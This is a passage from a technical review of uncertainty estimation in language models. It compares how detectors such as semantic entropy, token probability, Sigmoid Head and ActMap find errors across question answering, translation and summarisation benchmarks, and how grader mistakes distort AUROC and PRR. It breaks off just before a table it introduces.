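Calibration is worse on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA for every model. Wang and Zhang attribute this to harder questions and overconfidence. Difficulty alone could account for much of the gap. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Under that assumption, Qwen3-30B's average confidence was 97% on TriviaQA and 93% on HotpotQA, a drop of 4 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 37.

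The same figures give a minimum for the average confidence of its wrong answers. Right answers can't have a confidence above 100%, so under the same assumption

$$\text{average confidence of wrong answers} \geq \frac{\text{calibration error}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

This is 0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.90 on HotpotQA. Qwen3-30B's errors might therefore be about equally confident on both benchmarks, with more than twice as many of them on HotpotQA. A high calibration error on a hard benchmark doesn't show that the individual errors there are more confident. A stated confidence of 90% also doesn't mean that the answer has high token probability or that the model would repeat it.

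Changing how the model states its confidence also helps more on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA. The VPD method has the model list several candidate answers and "none of the above", with confidences that add up to one. For Qwen3-4B, this reduces the calibration error from 0.64 to 0.20 on HotpotQA and from 0.48 to 0.27 on TriviaQA. The AUROC rises from 0.73 to 0.80 on HotpotQA but only from 0.74 to 0.75 on TriviaQA. Wang and Zhang suggest that "none of the above" is especially helpful on hard questions because the model can assign its leftover confidence to that option.

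The best method also depends on the benchmark. On TriviaQA, VPD averaged over several samples has a mean AUROC of 0.840 across the four models, compared with 0.831 for SteerConf, which asks for confidence under prompts that encourage different degrees of caution. On HotpotQA, SteerConf leads by 0.858 to 0.841. These differences are small enough that another draw of 500 questions might reverse them.

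### Confident errors and accuracy

The mixture rule in the section on detector losses implies that a score that misses confident errors will have a lower AUROC on a benchmark where they make up more of the errors. Applying the rule to two benchmarks requires counting confident errors the same way on both, which neither Vashurin and colleagues nor Wang and Zhang did. Simhi and colleagues counted certain errors on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors on TriviaQA. The results of Ma and colleagues give the share of unanimous answers that were wrong on TriviaQA and CSQA. These studies use different definitions, and none covers HotpotQA or CoQA, so any claim that confident errors explain a detector's result on those two benchmarks is an inference.

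An uncertainty score doesn't necessarily detect errors better on benchmarks where the model is more accurate. Falcon-3-7B has an average quality of 0.56 on TriviaQA, and accuracies of 0.71 on MMLU and 0.78 on GSM8K. But semantic entropy has its highest prediction rejection ratio (PRR) on TriviaQA, at 0.581, compared with 0.463 on MMLU and 0.418 on GSM8K.

Accuracy can still affect a result, partly because an accurate model leaves few errors to test a detector on. DeepSeek-V3.2 got about 55 of Wang and Zhang's 500 TriviaQA questions wrong. With that many errors, an AUROC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, by a standard approximation. GPT-5-mini made about 22 errors on CoQA, which widens the margin to about 0.12.

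Grading mistakes also make up a larger share of the recorded errors when a model makes few real ones. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.85 on real errors, and the grader wrongly marks 3% of all answers as errors. Those answers are right, so the score separates them from other right answers no better than chance. If 11% of answers are marked wrong, as for DeepSeek-V3.2 on TriviaQA, 27% of the recorded errors are grading mistakes and the AUROC drops to 0.75. If 44% are marked wrong, as on HotpotQA, only 7% of the recorded errors are grading mistakes and the AUROC is 0.83. The measured values were 0.73 and 0.82. The 3% is hypothetical, so this shows only that a small rate of grading mistakes could produce a difference of that size, even if the model were equally confident in its real errors on both benchmarks.

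PRR has a different problem when accuracy is low. Vashurin and colleagues tested each score on greedy answers and again on the most probable of several sampled answers. On GSM8K, Falcon-3-7B's accuracy fell from 0.776 with greedy answers to 0.205 with the most probable samples. Perplexity's PRR rose from 0.326 to 1.000, while sequence probability's fell from 0.377 to −0.175. Selecting the most probable sample likely favours very short outputs without a full solution, which would explain why sequence probability then ranks answers worse than chance.

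A score can have a PRR of 1.000 here and still miss many errors. The calculation stops at 50% rejection, so the score only has to keep every right answer in the more certain half, which is easier when just a fifth of the answers are right. Even after the system rejected the other half, only 41% of the answers it accepted would be right (0.205 divided by 0.5).

### Supplied passages and questions that combine facts

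Detectors tend to do worse on CoQA, where the model answers from a passage, than on closed-book TriviaQA. In the CoCoA results, all four scores in the table have a lower PRR on CoQA, and the same is true for Mistral and Falcon.

Wang and Zhang's results mostly agree. The AUROC of semantic entropy is lower on CoQA than on TriviaQA for three models, falling from 0.81 to 0.74 for Qwen3-4B, from 0.82 to 0.71 for Qwen3-30B and from 0.71 to 0.69 for GPT-5-mini. It rises from 0.73 to 0.79 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

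Wang and Zhang suggest that a long conversation adds uncertainty that comparing responses doesn't fully capture. Alternatively, a model may misread a passage the same way each time, so its samples repeat the mistake. Zhou and colleagues found lower uncertainty when models followed a false passage, which shows that supplied text can make wrong answers look certain. But CoQA's passages aren't false, and its questions differ from TriviaQA's in other ways besides coming with a passage. These comparisons don't directly support either explanation.

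The need to combine facts could make errors easier or harder to detect. A HotpotQA question requires two facts, and the model can get either one wrong, so its wrong answers may vary more between samples, which helps semantic entropy detect them. But some questions, such as which of two magazines started first, have only two plausible answers. Two random guesses will agree half the time, so guessing looks more certain than it would on an open question. AUROCs are higher on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA for some models and lower for others, so they don't show which effect is stronger. A direct test would vary the number of facts while keeping the subject and difficulty similar.

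### Ambiguous questions

A model can be uncertain because a question has several good answers. Asked for the most common rock in the Earth's crust, it might output granite, which is right for the continents, or mafic rock, which is right for the ocean floor. Its sampled answers then differ in meaning even though all are acceptable, so semantic entropy wrongly signals an error.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tests whether information about ambiguity helps predict errors. It uses TriviaQA and AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions in which people marked the ambiguous questions and listed the acceptable answers. A Qwen model assigned the ambiguity labels for TriviaQA. All the questions are closed-book.

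Their starting point is a small neural network that learns to predict errors from an uncertainty score. They then train one such network for ambiguous questions, $E_a$, and another for unambiguous ones, $E_u$, and combine their predictions:

$$\hat{c} = (1-a)\,E_u + a\,E_a$$

In one version, $a$ is the assigned label, 0 or 1, and in the other it is a separate model's estimate of the probability of ambiguity. The table gives PRRs for Qwen3-14B. These come from trained predictors, so they aren't comparable with the PRRs of raw scores in the CoCoA paper. Mutual information, the last score, measures how much a model's earlier answers influence its next one, and its inventors designed it to ignore ambiguity.

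| Score | AmbigQA, no label | Assigned label | Predicted label | TriviaQA, no label | Assigned label | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Sequence probability | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.773 |
| Mutual information | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

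All four scores have lower PRRs on AmbigQA than on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found that the error rate rises steeply with semantic entropy on questions with little predicted ambiguity, but varies much less with entropy on highly ambiguous questions. This is direct evidence that ambiguity weakens the link between uncertainty and error, which fits the lower PRRs on AmbigQA.

The two datasets differ in more than ambiguity. Even on unambiguous questions, Qwen3-14B was right 55% of the time on AmbigQA and 76% on TriviaQA, according to the language model that graded its answers. Using the assigned labels also closes little of the gap between the datasets, which for semantic entropy shrinks only from 0.22 to 0.20. Ambiguity could still cause the gap, because knowing that a question is ambiguous doesn't make uncertainty more informative about it.

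The predicted labels help more than the assigned ones, which is odd if the benefit comes from knowing whether a question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But for mutual information on TriviaQA, the assigned label slightly lowers the PRR, from 0.204 to 0.196, while the predicted label raises it to 0.568. The model that predicts ambiguity on TriviaQA isn't very good at it (AUROC 0.62), so its predictions probably carry other information about whether the answer is right. Its candidate features include other uncertainty scores, the grouping of samples by meaning, and the language model's hidden states, all of which could help predict errors on unambiguous questions too.

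The share of TriviaQA questions that are ambiguous is also uncertain. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put it at about 16%, but their accuracy figures imply a much higher share. Qwen3-14B's accuracy is 0.719 overall, 0.675 on ambiguous questions and 0.759 on unambiguous ones. Since the overall accuracy must be a weighted average of the other two, this implies that about 48% of the questions had the ambiguous label. The figures for their other four models imply nearly the same share. Either the labelling model marked far more questions as ambiguous than expected, or the researchers evaluated a set with a different mix.

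Their third dataset, NCQA, shows how much the number of acceptable answers can affect a detector's score. Its questions are yes-or-no, and both answers count as right when the evidence conflicts. Qwen3-14B was right on all of these ambiguous questions and on 56% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 92% on 100 test questions. Its eight errors were all on the unambiguous questions, which numbered about 18. Semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.086 without ambiguity labels and 0.968 with the assigned ones. The label nearly determines the result, because an answer to an ambiguous question can't be wrong.

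### Misconceptions and the claim that uncertainty doesn't matter on TriviaQA

TruthfulQA's questions target popular misconceptions, so models should make many confident errors on it. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) compare it with TriviaQA using two scores that require no sampling. One estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The other estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question having more than one plausible answer.

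The epistemic score measures how sensitive the answer's average token probability $\bar{p}$ is to small changes in the model's parameters $\theta$. If the parameters could plausibly have ended up slightly different, the variance of $\bar{p}$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{p}) \approx g^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta)\,g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\,\bar{p}$$

The covariance matrix is far too large to estimate for a language model. Grünefeld and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which treats all parameters as equally uncertain and independent. The score then becomes the squared length of the gradient, $\lVert g \rVert^2$. The aleatoric score is the average of $p_l(1-p_l)$ over the answer's tokens. For the three-token answer "Olympia", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, it is (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.17.

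The table gives the average AUROC over four language models.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Epistemic and aleatoric combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

P(True) is best on TriviaQA, and the combined score is best on TruthfulQA. The order changes mainly because P(True) is 0.14 lower on TruthfulQA. That drop makes sense if the models have learned the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests, since a model asked to check such an answer will tend to rate it as true. The combined score barely differs between the benchmarks, and the epistemic score is close to chance on both, which is weak support for Grünefeld and colleagues' conclusion that their scores are most informative when a question creates a conflict between plausible answers.

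Zhou and colleagues also report low AUROCs on TruthfulQA for average log-probability, and *The Confidence Manifold* reports low AUROCs there for semantic entropy. The results for TriviaQA are harder to reconcile. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that uncertainty and correctness are largely independent on TriviaQA because a model may be equally confident in right and wrong answers when it recalls facts.

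If uncertainty and correctness were independent on TriviaQA, every uncertainty score would have an AUROC near 0.5. Wang and Zhang measured 0.71 to 0.82 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, Tong and colleagues measured 0.708, and Zhou and colleagues measured 0.77 to 0.81 for average log-probability. These studies used different models and graders, so the link between uncertainty and correctness doesn't depend on one unusual set-up. Even in Grünefeld and colleagues' results, P(True) reaches 0.69. Their claim of independence fits the epistemic score and semantic entropy in their experiment, but not TriviaQA in general.

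Grünefeld and colleagues don't count confident errors, but the mixture rule gives the share that would produce their overall AUROC of 0.55 for semantic entropy. Using the AUROCs that Tan and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on the two kinds of error, 93% of errors would have to be self-consistent. The highest share Tan and colleagues found on TriviaQA was 32%, so differences in sampling, grading or the choice of questions are a more likely reason for the low AUROC than an unusually large share of confident errors.

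## Why is token probability a different signal in translation and summarisation?

A sentence usually has many good translations, and an article has many good summaries. A model that has learned this divides its probability among them, so it can assign a low probability to a good text and appear uncertain. This is the opposite of a confident error, where the model assigns a high probability to a bad text. Both happen in translation and summarisation, and correcting for one does not correct for the other.

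Suppose a correct translation involves three word choices with four equally good options each. If the model gives each option a probability of 0.25 and is certain of everything else, the sequence probability is 0.25³, or about 0.016. In another sentence, the model gets a name wrong but gives it a probability of 0.95, and is certain of every other word. The sequence probability is then 0.95, so the translation with the error looks far safer. Averaging over the tokens doesn't reverse the order. At 33 tokens each, about the WMT average, the length-normalised probability is 0.88 for the correct translation and 0.998 for the one with the wrong name.

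Most sentences can be translated correctly in several ways. One more choice among four equally likely synonyms divides the sequence probability by four, whereas a translation with a wrong name at probability 0.95 has a sequence probability only 4% lower than an otherwise equal one with the right name at 0.99. Differences in sequence probability between translations can therefore depend more on how many phrasings were possible than on whether there is a mistake.

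### How widely translation models spread their probability

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how widely networks trained only to translate spread probability across possible translations. They drew 10,000 French translations of each English sentence, and on average these covered only 24.9% of the model's probability. Some of the spread comes from synonyms and alternative constructions, and some arises because the model may have to choose a gender, number or tense that the English sentence leaves open.

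Ten people's translations of the same 500 sentences help show how much of the spread is legitimate. If the model's distribution matched human usage, two translations sampled from it should resemble each other as much as translations by two people do. By BLEU, two human translations into French scored 44.5 against each other, while two model samples scored only 28.6. For German, the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. Valid alternatives therefore explain only part of the spread. The model also gives some probability to translations that people would be unlikely to write, so a low probability isn't always a false alarm.

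Ott and colleagues also found a confident error specific to translation. In 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs, the "translation" was largely a copy of the source sentence. The models gave the first word of a copy a low probability, about the rate of copies in the training data, but after three copied words they continued copying with near certainty. A whole copy can therefore have a probability close to 1%. A good translation in which four words each have four equally likely synonyms has a probability of only 0.4%, so a search for the most probable output would rank the copy higher. Ott and colleagues point out that this could happen even if the model matched its training data perfectly.

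### Adding up the probability of the alternatives

*Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) looked for the same spread in Whisper, a speech model that can either transcribe a recording or translate it into English. Most output tokens had a probability near 1 in transcription, but the probabilities were much lower in translation, where several candidate tokens often had clearly higher probabilities than the rest. At one point in translating a Vietnamese sentence, the model divided most of its probability among a comma, "like" and "such as", all of which were reasonable. Translation is also harder than transcription, so some of the difference may be real uncertainty.

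Their remedy is to give each word credit for its alternatives. For text translation, it works as follows:

1. Sort the token probabilities at one position from highest to lowest.
2. Find every drop between neighbours that is larger than 0.1 and also larger than 30% of the higher probability.
3. Cut the list at the last such drop. The tokens above the cut are the "dominant" ones.
4. If the model wrote a dominant token, score it with the total probability of all dominant tokens. Otherwise, score it with its own probability.
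5. Average the scores over the sentence.

If the probabilities are 0.38, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.03, and the rest are smaller, only the drop from 0.24 to 0.03 is large enough, so any of the top three tokens gets a score of 0.92. In the opening example, each of the three free choices rises from 0.25 to 1, so the good translation no longer gets a low score. The wrong name stays at 0.95 and still isn't flagged as an error.

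The method can even hide errors that plain probability would reveal. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.4. Both names are dominant, so if the model writes the wrong one, it scores 0.9 instead of 0.4. The method doesn't distinguish synonyms from conflicting claims. Dinh and Niehues found a similar problem in the smallest version of Whisper, which translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it." After "There we", the dominant tokens were "are", "have" and "go", which are all likely in English but had nothing to do with the recording. The method worked better on larger versions of Whisper, which translated better.

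The measure of success was Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Across translation, summarisation and maths problems, the new method's correlation with output quality was about 0.2 higher than that of sequence probability. But sequence probability multiplies token probabilities, while the new method averages its token scores, so some of the gain may come from removing the effect of length. Mean token entropy, which is also an average, helps to check this. In the four speech translation tests, entropy had correlations of 0.30 to 0.40, nearly as high as the new method's 0.31 to 0.42, while sequence probability had 0.05 to 0.21. In the four text translation tests, entropy had correlations of at most 0.17, and the new method had at least 0.22. Adding up the alternatives therefore seems to help with text,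 but the speech results are weak evidence for it.

Pearson correlation also makes sequence probability look worse than it is at ranking translations. Suppose five translations have qualities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their sequence probabilities are 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². The probabilities rank the translations perfectly, and their logarithms have a correlation of 1 with quality. The raw probabilities have a correlation of only 0.71, because four of the five are practically zero. In the CoCoA results, sequence probability was fairly useful on both WMT sets when measured by PRR, which ignores such differences in scale.

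### Scoring each word separately

Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, trace the problem to the way models produce probabilities. The last step in a language model is the softmax function, which makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. Two equally good words can therefore have at most 0.5 each. They replace it with the sigmoid function, which turns each token's logit $z$ into a separate number between 0 and 1:

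$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This alone isn't enough, because each training example contains only one translation. Suppose the training data translates "Ich werde anfangen" as "I will begin" half the time and as "I will start" the other half. If every example counts the word it doesn't use as wrong, "begin" is right only half the time, and the best score for it is still 0.5.

Their solution is to leave plausible alternatives out of the training signal. They keep the original model fixed and add a second output layer, the Sigmoid Head, which uses the same final hidden state. At each position, training raises the score of the reference token $y^*$ and lowers the scores of ten other sampled tokens. The sample $N$ excludes the dominant tokens, which they identify with the method from their earlier paper. The loss is

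$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^*) - \sum_{v \in N} \log\big(1 - p(v)\big)$$

Training raises the score of "start" when it is the reference word, but leaves it unchanged when the reference is "begin", because "start" is dominant there. Both words can therefore end up with scores near 1. After training, the original model still generates the text, and the product of the new layer's token scores measures the text's quality.

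Excluding dominant tokens probably leaves many of the original model's confident errors in the new layer, although Dinh and Niehues didn't test this directly. If the original model strongly favours a wrong token, that token is dominant too, so training never lowers its score at that position. Raising the right token's score doesn't lower the wrong token's score either, because sigmoid scores, unlike softmax probabilities, don't have to sum to one.

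The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the quality of the models' own translations. BoostedProb is the published name of the 2025 method. COMET Kiwi is a separate model trained on human ratings of translations. The small Transformer was trained only on translations, while DeltaLM is a pretrained multilingual model that Dinh and Niehues trained further on translations. Tower is a translation-focused language model with 7 billion parameters, and OLMo is a general-purpose one with 1 billion.

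| Model and test set | Sequence probability | BoostedProb | Sigmoid Head | COMET Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer, WMT22 English to German | 0.199 | 0.367 | 0.586 | 0.722 |
| DeltaLM, WMT22 English to German | 0.165 | 0.291 | 0.515 | 0.634 |
| Tower, WMT24 English to German | 0.148 | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.562 |
| Tower, WMT24 English to Spanish | 0.183 | 0.446 | 0.415 | 0.525 |
| OLMo, WMT24 English to German | 0.195 | 0.398 | 0.606 | 0.588 |

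The Sigmoid Head does better than sequence probability in every row, but BoostedProb does better than the Sigmoid Head for Tower's translations into Spanish and, in a result not in the table, Korean. The comparison between the Sigmoid Head and sequence probability is fairer than the one in the 2025 paper because both methods multiply token scores. Length could still contribute to the difference, because a product of scores near 1 shrinks more slowly as a sentence grows.

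Excluding dominant tokens helps some models more than others. On WMT22, it raised DeltaLM's correlation from 0.209 to 0.508 but the small Transformer's only from 0.521 to 0.588.

The quality figures in the table come from XCOMET, a neural model that compares a translation with its source and a reference translation. XCOMET is in the same family as COMET Kiwi, which may give COMET Kiwi an advantage. Correlations were lower when Dinh and Niehues used human ratings instead. On WMT24, Tower's average correlations were 0.058 for sequence probability, 0.170 for BoostedProb, 0.217 for the Sigmoid Head and 0.377 for COMET Kiwi. On biomedical texts, the Sigmoid Head (0.325) and BoostedProb (0.314) were nearly equal, and both were ahead of COMET Kiwi (0.197), which had been trained on WMT data. Tower only scored these translations, which other systems had produced, so the results don't show whether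 the methods can find a model's own confident errors.

The results were less encouraging when Dinh and Niehues tested OLMo's own answers on TruthfulQA. They measured log loss, which heavily penalises a confidence close to 1 in a wrong answer or close to 0 in a right one. The Sigmoid Head reduced it from 9.42 to 1.70, which is still worse than the 0.69 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. On GSM8K, its loss was 0.64, slightly better than that baseline. Log loss doesn't measure ranking alone, so the Sigmoid Head might still rank the TruthfulQA answers usefully.

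### Finding the wrong words

A reader of a translation may want to know which words to check, as well as whether the translation is good overall. A model can be asked to state its confidence in each word, and that confidence needn't be low just because the word has synonyms. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared such statements with token probability and entropy. It used WMT24 translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by the language models Aya23 and Llama3-70B, in which human annotators had marked the errors.

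The researchers tried five ways of asking the model how certain it was about a translation. In one, the model listed every doubtful passage. In the others, it rated each word or token, either with a number from 0 to 1 or with one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The prompts didn't mention that the translation was the model's own.

The table gives averages over the five languages, with Aya23 first and Llama3-70B second in each cell. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision (the share of flagged tokens that are wrong) and $R$ is recall (the share of wrong tokens that are flagged).

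| Signal | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.04, 0.06 | not applicable |
| Token probability | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.15, 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.62, 0.59 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.06, 0.05 |
| Number for each word | 0.60, 0.62 | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.26, 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.53, 0.59 | 0.10, 0.17 | 0.12, 0.09 |

None of these signals finds wrong words reliably. An F1 of 0.17 could mean that the model finds 30% of the wrong tokens and that only 12% of its flags are correct. Finding errors is hard partly because they are rare. Only about one token in twenty is wrong, judging by the F1 of random flags, which roughly equals the share of wrong tokens. This also makes a low calibration error easy to achieve, since giving every token a confidence of 0.95 would be enough.

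Entropy is slightly ahead of token probability here, but the 2025 study by Dinh and Niehues found the reverse. They used the Matthews correlation, where 0 means no better than chance, to test how well each signal identified wrong words. Entropy scored almost exactly 0, while token probability scored 0.11 and 0.14 for their two models. This is probably because their models were scoring other systems' translations. Entropy is the same whichever word comes next, so it can't show that another system chose an unlikely word. In the study by Marashian and colleagues, the models wrote the words themselves, so entropy and probability would usually agree.

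One of their examples shows how token probability can fail on individual words. Llama3-70B or Aya23 (which one isn't specified) mistranslated the mock-archaic "Plougheth mine feeldes" into Russian, writing that the fields were being irrigated. The Russian for "my" was correct but had a probability of only 0.086, perhaps because the sentence could begin in many ways. The wrong verb consisted of four tokens with probabilities of 0.174, 0.93, 0.914 and 0.894, because the first token almost fixed the rest of the word. Over the seven tokens, the AUROC of token probability is 2/12, or 0.17, because most of the wrong tokens had higher probabilities than the right ones. When asked, the model rated the three correct tokens "very certain" and the four wrong ones "very uncertain".

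That example is unusually favourable to stated confidence, but the two kinds of signal generally differ. The rank correlation between them averaged at most 0.17 for any method and model. Both are slightly better than chance and they seldom agree, so combining them might find more errors than using either alone.

### Probable summaries that the article doesn't support

Like translations, summaries have many valid wordings, and the model also has to choose which facts to include. But the article has to support the summary, and token probability doesn't measure whether it does. Suppose an article mentions "the mayor of Lyon" without a name. The model might add a name it learned in training and give it a probability of 0.95, even though the name doesn't appear in the article. The name might be out of date, or it might be correct but still unsupported by the article.

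Dinh and Niehues tested their 2025 method on XSum with three language models. For the models with 560 million and 3 billion parameters, sequence probability correlated with quality at 0.11 and 0.14, compared with 0.22 and 0.23 for the new method. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the correlations for sequence probability, entropy and the new method were all within 0.01 of zero. These results are hard to interpret because the quality label was BARTScore, the average log-probability that another language model gives the summary when it has the article as input. A probable but unsupported summary could therefore get a good label. Dinh and Niehues acknowledge that the label may be at fault.

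Detectors are easier to assess when the labels record whether the source supports the summary. In *ACTMAP*, Dardini and Calegari (2026) tested detectors on CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles with summaries several sentences long. They split each generated summary into sentences and used MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, to compare each one with the article. A summary counted as factual only if the article supported every sentence. The label therefore measures faithfulness to the article, not truth in general.

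Their own detector, ActMap, records the model's hidden states at every layer as the model generates text. ActMap reduces these states to a fixed set of statistics, such as the average in each quarter of the text and the change from start to end. A small classifier then learns from labelled examples which patterns go with errors. The table compares ActMap with other detectors on three instruction-tuned models. One of these, TAD, is also a trained detector and uses attention and token probabilities. Each cell gives the AUROC on TriviaQA, then on CNN/DailyMail.

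| Detector | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.84 → 0.58 | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.78 → 0.52 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.84 → 0.58 | 0.79 → 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 → 0.51 | 0.80 → 0.48 | 0.71 → 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.82 → 0.53 | 0.79 → 0.56 | 0.77 → 0.58 |
| TAD | 0.84 → 0.68 | 0.85 → 0.73 | 0.79 → 0.68 |
| ActMap | 0.89 → 0.71 | 0.88 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.69 |

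All the untrained scores perform close to chance on summaries. Semantic entropy probably does poorly because two summaries with slightly different facts don't entail each other, so it counts them as different meanings even if both are faithful.

The low results for perplexity and token entropy don't prove that the unsupported statements were confident errors. A model may be unsure of a false detail, but that uncertainty may barely change the average. Suppose a summary has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and five of them drop to 0.5 because the model is guessing. The length-normalised probability falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. Ordinary differences in wording could change it by more than that. Scoring each sentence separately would show whether the signal is missing or hidden by averaging.

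ActMap's higher AUROC shows that the hidden states contain some information about faithfulness, but ActMap is of limited practical use. Half of the summaries in the Qwen3-8B test set were not factual, and rejecting the 20% that ActMap rated most doubtful lowered that share only to 43%.

The detector also had to be trained on summaries. When Dardini and Calegari trained it on question answering and applied it to summaries from the same model, the AUROC was 0.51. When they trained it on summaries and applied it to question answering, the AUROC was 0.54. Detectors trained on TriviaQA averaged 0.84 on Natural Questions, so the classifier can transfer between datasets when the task is similar. Wrong trivia answers and unsupported summaries may therefore produce different patterns in the hidden states. But the two tasks also differ in length and in how the labels were made, and either difference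 could prevent the classifier from transferring.

### Graded quality compared with right or wrong

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, give a definition that covers all these tasks. A quality function $s$ compares the output $y$ with a true response $y_{\text{true}}$ and returns a number from 0 to 1. The aim is to find a function $g$ that predicts this number from the prompt $x$ and the output alone:

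$$g(x, y) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[s(y, y_{\text{true}}) \mid x, y\big]$$

For trivia, $s$ can be 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for anything else, so $g$ is the probability of being right. For translation, $s$ might be a COMET score, which reflects accuracy, fluency and style together. A prediction of 0.8 then means the translation is probably fairly good, not that it has an 80% chance of being correct.

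AlignScore, when used to compare a summary with its article, ignores whether the summary is well written or includes the main point, so a sentence copied from the article would score very well. It would probably also have a high token probability, since copying is easy to continue once it has begun. This may be one reason why sequence probability does better than semantic entropy on XSum in the CoCoA results. In translation, copying the source also gives a high probability, but the result is useless. Copying can therefore make token probability look like a good signal in summarisation and a bad one in translation.

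A detector can also rank translations perfectly by graded quality while being no better than chance at finding serious errors. Suppose five translations have COMET scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The one at 0.80 reads well but contains a wrong name, and the two below it are clumsy but accurate. An uncertainty score that ranks them in this order, from least to most uncertain, has a PRR of 1. But its AUROC for finding the wrong name is 0.5, because the translation with the error scores higher on uncertainty than two of the accurate ones and lower than the other two.

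A PRR on WMT therefore can't be compared directly with an AUROC on TriviaQA. Converting one scale to the other wouldn't help, because they measure success at different tasks. Even two equal PRRs can represent very different gains. Suppose perfect ordering would raise average COMET from 0.87 to 0.90 on a translation benchmark, and average accuracy from 0.69 to 0.95 on a trivia benchmark. A PRR of 0.5 would then mean a gain of 0.015 in COMET but 0.13 in accuracy.

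A more direct comparison would have people mark whether each translation contains a serious error, and then compute AUROC over whole translations, as is done for whole trivia answers. The WMT24 annotations already distinguish major from minor errors. Marashian and colleagues combined the two and scored individual tokens, so their AUROCs of about 0.6 don't provide that comparison either.

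## How much of a detector's result comes from the grading?

Changing the grader can move a detector's AUROC by more than 0.2 and reverse the ranking of two detectors. Researchers compute AUROC and PRR from the grader's verdicts, so the grader's mistakes affect both metrics. The best-documented distortion comes from graders that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. These graders tend to mark long correct answers as wrong, which favours any detector whose score rises with answer length. Language-model judges do this less but make other mistakes.

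### Random and systematic mistakes

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive what a grader's mistakes do to AUROC. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and $b$ the share marked wrong that are really right. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

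$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Random grading mistakes therefore pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion. The detectors stay in the same order as long as $a + b$ is below 1, but the gaps between them shrink and become harder to tell from chance. The same rate of grading mistakes shrinks these gaps more when the model makes few real errors, as in the earlier comparison of TriviaQA and HotpotQA. If a grader flips a random share $p$ of the verdicts, and right and wrong answers are equally common, then $a = b = p$ and the formula becomes $(1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + p$, as in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025).

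Grading mistakes are worse when they depend on the detector's score, because they then affect some detectors more than others. If the grader tends to reject correct answers that a detector rates as uncertain, the detector gets credit for catching errors that aren't there. The grader may instead reject correct answers that the detector rates as safe, and these are then counted as confident errors that the model never made. A larger test set would not correct either problem.

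### Length as a shared cause

ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure used in many of these studies, usually comes as an F1 score, which falls when an answer contains words that aren't in the reference. If the reference has $m$ words and an answer of $n$ words contains all of them in order, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+m}$$

Suppose the reference answer to the earlier question about Zeus is "Olympia". The answer "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" has eight words, so it scores 2/9, or 0.22. Researchers commonly require a score of 0.3 or 0.5, so they would mark this correct answer wrong with either threshold. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, any answer of six words or more fails. Wrong answers can also pass. If the reference is "the Battle of Hastings", the answer "the Battle of Agincourt" scores 0.75.

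One such mistake can change which detector looks best. The table shows five answers to different questions, each with a one-word reference and a made-up uncertainty score that doesn't depend on answer length.

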